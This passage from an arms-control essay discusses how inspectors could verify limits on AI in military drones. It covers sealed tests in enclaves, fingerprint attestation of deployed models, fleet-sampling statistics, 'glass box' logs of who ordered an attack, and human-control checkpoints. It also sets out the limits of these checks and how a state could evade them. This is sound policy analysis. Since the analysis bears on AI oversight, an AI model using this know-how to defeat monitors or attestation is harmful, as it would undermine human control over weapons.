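3. The inspector gives the state a commitment to the test images, without showing them. From now on, neither side can substitute another file unnoticed.
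4. Both sides read the short program that will run the test. The chip signs a statement that the enclave is running this program.
5. Each side loads its encrypted files. The program recalculates both fingerprints and stops if either is wrong.
6. The enclave releases one signed line with the two fingerprints and the word "pass" or "fail", then erases everything else.

The limit of 12 false alarms allows for chance. If the model's true false-alarm rate were 2%, it would make 12 or fewer false alarms only about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the rate is lower. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass this part of the test about 79% of the time. The test also needs tanks because a model that marked nothing would make no false alarms and pass this part.

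If the enclave works properly, a pass proves that a particular file met an agreed standard on images its developers had not seen. It does not show that the images represent a real mission, that the drone's camera would supply pictures of the same quality, or that operators would catch the remaining errors. The inspector also has no evidence yet that any drone carries version 7.

Even a one-word test result can reveal a secret if the inspector can choose the images freely. A test using only images taken at dusk would expose a weakness at dusk, and ten tests under different conditions would give a rough picture of where the model fails. The agreement therefore has to fix the mix of conditions and limit the number of tests. Someone both sides trust, or the program itself, would have to confirm that the sealed images match the agreed mix.

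*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that followed a similar sequence, using Amazon's enclaves and the language model Llama-3.1. The researchers asked the model 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave handled fewer than two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on the graphics chip. The researchers expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary use.

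They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model under somewhat different settings. The protocol can certify that one file is a compressed version of another, but inspectors would still be testing a different model from the one in use. This should be less of a problem for a recognition model small enough to run on a drone.

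The greater difficulty is that everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer. China or Russia might not accept a result signed by American hardware. Running the test on several makers' chips would make a false result harder to produce, but, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, breaking one enclave would be enough to leak the model. States could build the equipment together instead. Britain and Norway began a joint project on warhead dismantlement in 2007 and developed a detector that turned a secret radiation measurement into a green or red light. Engineers from both countries could examine its design before either country had to rely on it.

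### From the tested model to the fleet

To check the deployment claim, inspectors have to compare the fingerprint of the tested software with that of the software on deployed drones. A security chip in each drone could compute the fingerprint at start-up and sign the result. For each check, the inspector would send a new random number and require the chip to include it in the answer, which shows that the answer is not an old recording.

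*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the maturity of 20 such tools for commercial AI services. It puts enclave attestation two to three years from general use, because the hardware exists but the four large suppliers examined do not offer attestation in their AI services. Zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari made the ratings himself, and a second person who re-rated seven of the tools agreed exactly on five. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system. That is the normal situation in arms control, where the state under inspection owns the drones and controls everything around the chip.

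Inspectors can check a random sample of drones rather than the whole fleet, and the formula for a run of trials without a failure also gives the sample size. If 5% of a large fleet runs an undeclared model, checking 59 randomly chosen drones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Fleet size hardly affects this number unless the fleet is small. In a fleet of 200 with ten drones running the undeclared model, about 51 checks would give the same chance.

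The calculation depends on several conditions that are hard to meet:

| Situation | Result of 59 checks |
|---|---|
| 5% of drones differ and every check is reliable | 95% chance of finding one |
| 5% differ, but each check misses half the violations it meets | 78% chance |
| 0.1% differ and every check is reliable | 6% chance |
| None differ, but each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm | 45% chance of at least one false accusation |

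The second row assumes that the checks fail independently. If they all share a flaw, checking more drones does not help. Inspectors also need a complete list of drones to choose from, and 59 drones at one airbase are not a random sample of the fleet. The last row shows why a mismatch should lead to a second examination before anyone makes a public accusation.

Chemical weapons inspectors have experience visiting secret sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access, hosts may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and switch off computers, as long as they try to address the inspectors' concern in other ways. For drones, the hosts might bring a randomly chosen aircraft to an empty hangar, cover its sensors and let one inspector connect an agreed reader to the security chip. This would protect most of the design. But states may not use such rules. In the convention's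 first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection, which a state that suspects a violation can demand at short notice.

Mittelsteadt suggests monitoring between visits. A device on the drone could regularly recalculate the software's fingerprint and broadcast it, or a sensor could monitor the processor's faint radio emissions for changes. In research he cites, such a sensor detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But nobody had tested this method on learned models, and power lines, jamming and ageing circuits could disturb it. An armed force would also be reluctant to put a transmitter on a drone in wartime, since the enemy could use the signal to find the drone.

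### Sealed records of who decided

Inspectors cannot watch each attack, so Gubrud and Altmann propose collecting evidence for a later inquiry. When an operator orders an attack, the control station would save what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, the command, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. A sealed device called a "glass box", whose design is public, would store only the time and a cryptographic hash of the record.

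The station sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fires. International inspectors periodically collect the data from both boxes. If someone later accuses the state of an illegal autonomous attack, the state can produce the relevant record and withhold the rest. Inspectors can then check that the fingerprint matches and that the order came before the shot.

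The stored fingerprints would make it difficult to alter the record of an attack afterwards. They would be weaker evidence of what happened at the time because, as Gubrud and Altmann admit, it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. A valid record might also show an officer approving a target after half a second. Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen database of fingerprints would reveal only "strings of gibberish", but the stored times would show how many attacks a force had made and when, which would be useful to an enemy.

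Their 2013 paper calls the scheme a sketch, and no armed force appears to have adopted it. Ansari reports that two civilian suppliers, Anthropic and Google, now use a similar technique, signing the intermediate reasoning of some models so that their own systems can detect alterations. An agentic targeting system could keep similar signed records. At present, though, the signatures let the supplier check its own records but don't give outsiders independent proof.

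Mittelsteadt proposes letting inspectors examine a small part of the weapon. Designers would divide the weapon into secret "quarantine zones", such as navigation, and inspectable "verification zones", such as the program that releases the weapon. A checkpoint between them would accept a firing command only from a human-controlled source. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code and trace where the commands come from. If a command could come from a quarantine zone, they would have to assume that AI might send it.

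Relying on a checkpoint reduces the amount of code that inspectors have to read, but few existing weapons have the clear divisions this requires, so it would mostly suit new designs. A checkpoint can also show that a drone needs an officer's signal to fire, but not that the officer has more than nominal control.

The table compares the main tools as they stood in late 2026.

| Tool | Claim it supports | Maturity | Main thing to trust |
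|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | Process; identity of a file | Routine in civilian computing | That the original file was genuine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Test | Research; seconds per image for small models | The mathematics and the choice of test |
| Test in an enclave | Test | Working prototype, 2025 | The chip's manufacturer |
| Hardware attestation | Deployment | On sale for cloud servers; unproven against states | The security chip and the list of drones |
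| Sealed logs | Use | Concept for weapons; partial civilian equivalents | The recording equipment |
| Managed access | Mainly process and deployment | Established for chemical sites | The hosts' cooperation |

### Deterrence or false confidence

None of these tools gives certainty, so their value depends partly on how a state tempted to cheat would react to them. Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* argues that later inquiries, routine inspections and national intelligence would together be enough to deter such a state, and that no state would take the risk for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Mittelsteadt similarly thinks that a check can help just by leaving a state unsure whether it will be caught.

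Suppose a state secretly puts a forbidden model on 5% of its drones and inspectors check 20 drones a year. The chance of discovery is about 64% in the first year and 95% over three years. If *p* is the chance of discovery, *G* the gain from undiscovered cheating and *L* the loss on discovery, the state should expect to lose by cheating when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. With *p* at 64%, *L* only has to exceed about 56% of *G*.

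This argument was stronger in 2013, when the benefits were hypothetical. Forces in Ukraine have since reportedly used munitions that finish an attack without human approval, which can help when the enemy jams their communications. A state may now gain a lot by breaking a voluntary arrangement, and it may face little more than criticism. Timing also matters. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect a violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit of it. An inspector might discover a large secret test programme in time, but soldiers can change a setting in seconds, and the inspector would probably find out only after the attack.

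The case against partial checks is that governments may relax too much after a good result. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how an early system of nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites during the 1980s, but the extent of its secret weapons programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections of a declared drone fleet could have the same gap, which other sources of information may help to fill. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check limits on civilian AI research, including whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering, but describes some as not ready for use.

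How much a test result should reassure a government depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour has put a forbidden model on some drones. If the neighbour passes a fleet inspection that would catch half of all cheats, the estimate should fall to about 11%. If it passes only the sealed test of version 7, the estimate should hardly change, because a neighbour with the forbidden model on other drones could pass that test without tampering with it.

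Demanding too much certainty can also limit what an agreement covers. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections. Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government could accept, not a scientific finding. He expects a similar dispute over AI to reinforce itself, because states that fear spying will restrict access, the missing information will create doubt, and opponents of an agreement will use that doubt to demand still more access.

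Partial checks therefore seem worthwhile when cheating on a useful scale would involve many drones or a long test programme, and when the published result specifies which claim inspectors checked. They are a poor basis for trusting a rival's promise about a setting on one weapon. Daley recommends that states jointly measure what each tool detects and what it leaks before they negotiate limits, as seismologists did for two decades before the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. Two governments could start by running the sealed test on a civilian recognition model, since neither would lose a secret if the enclave failed.
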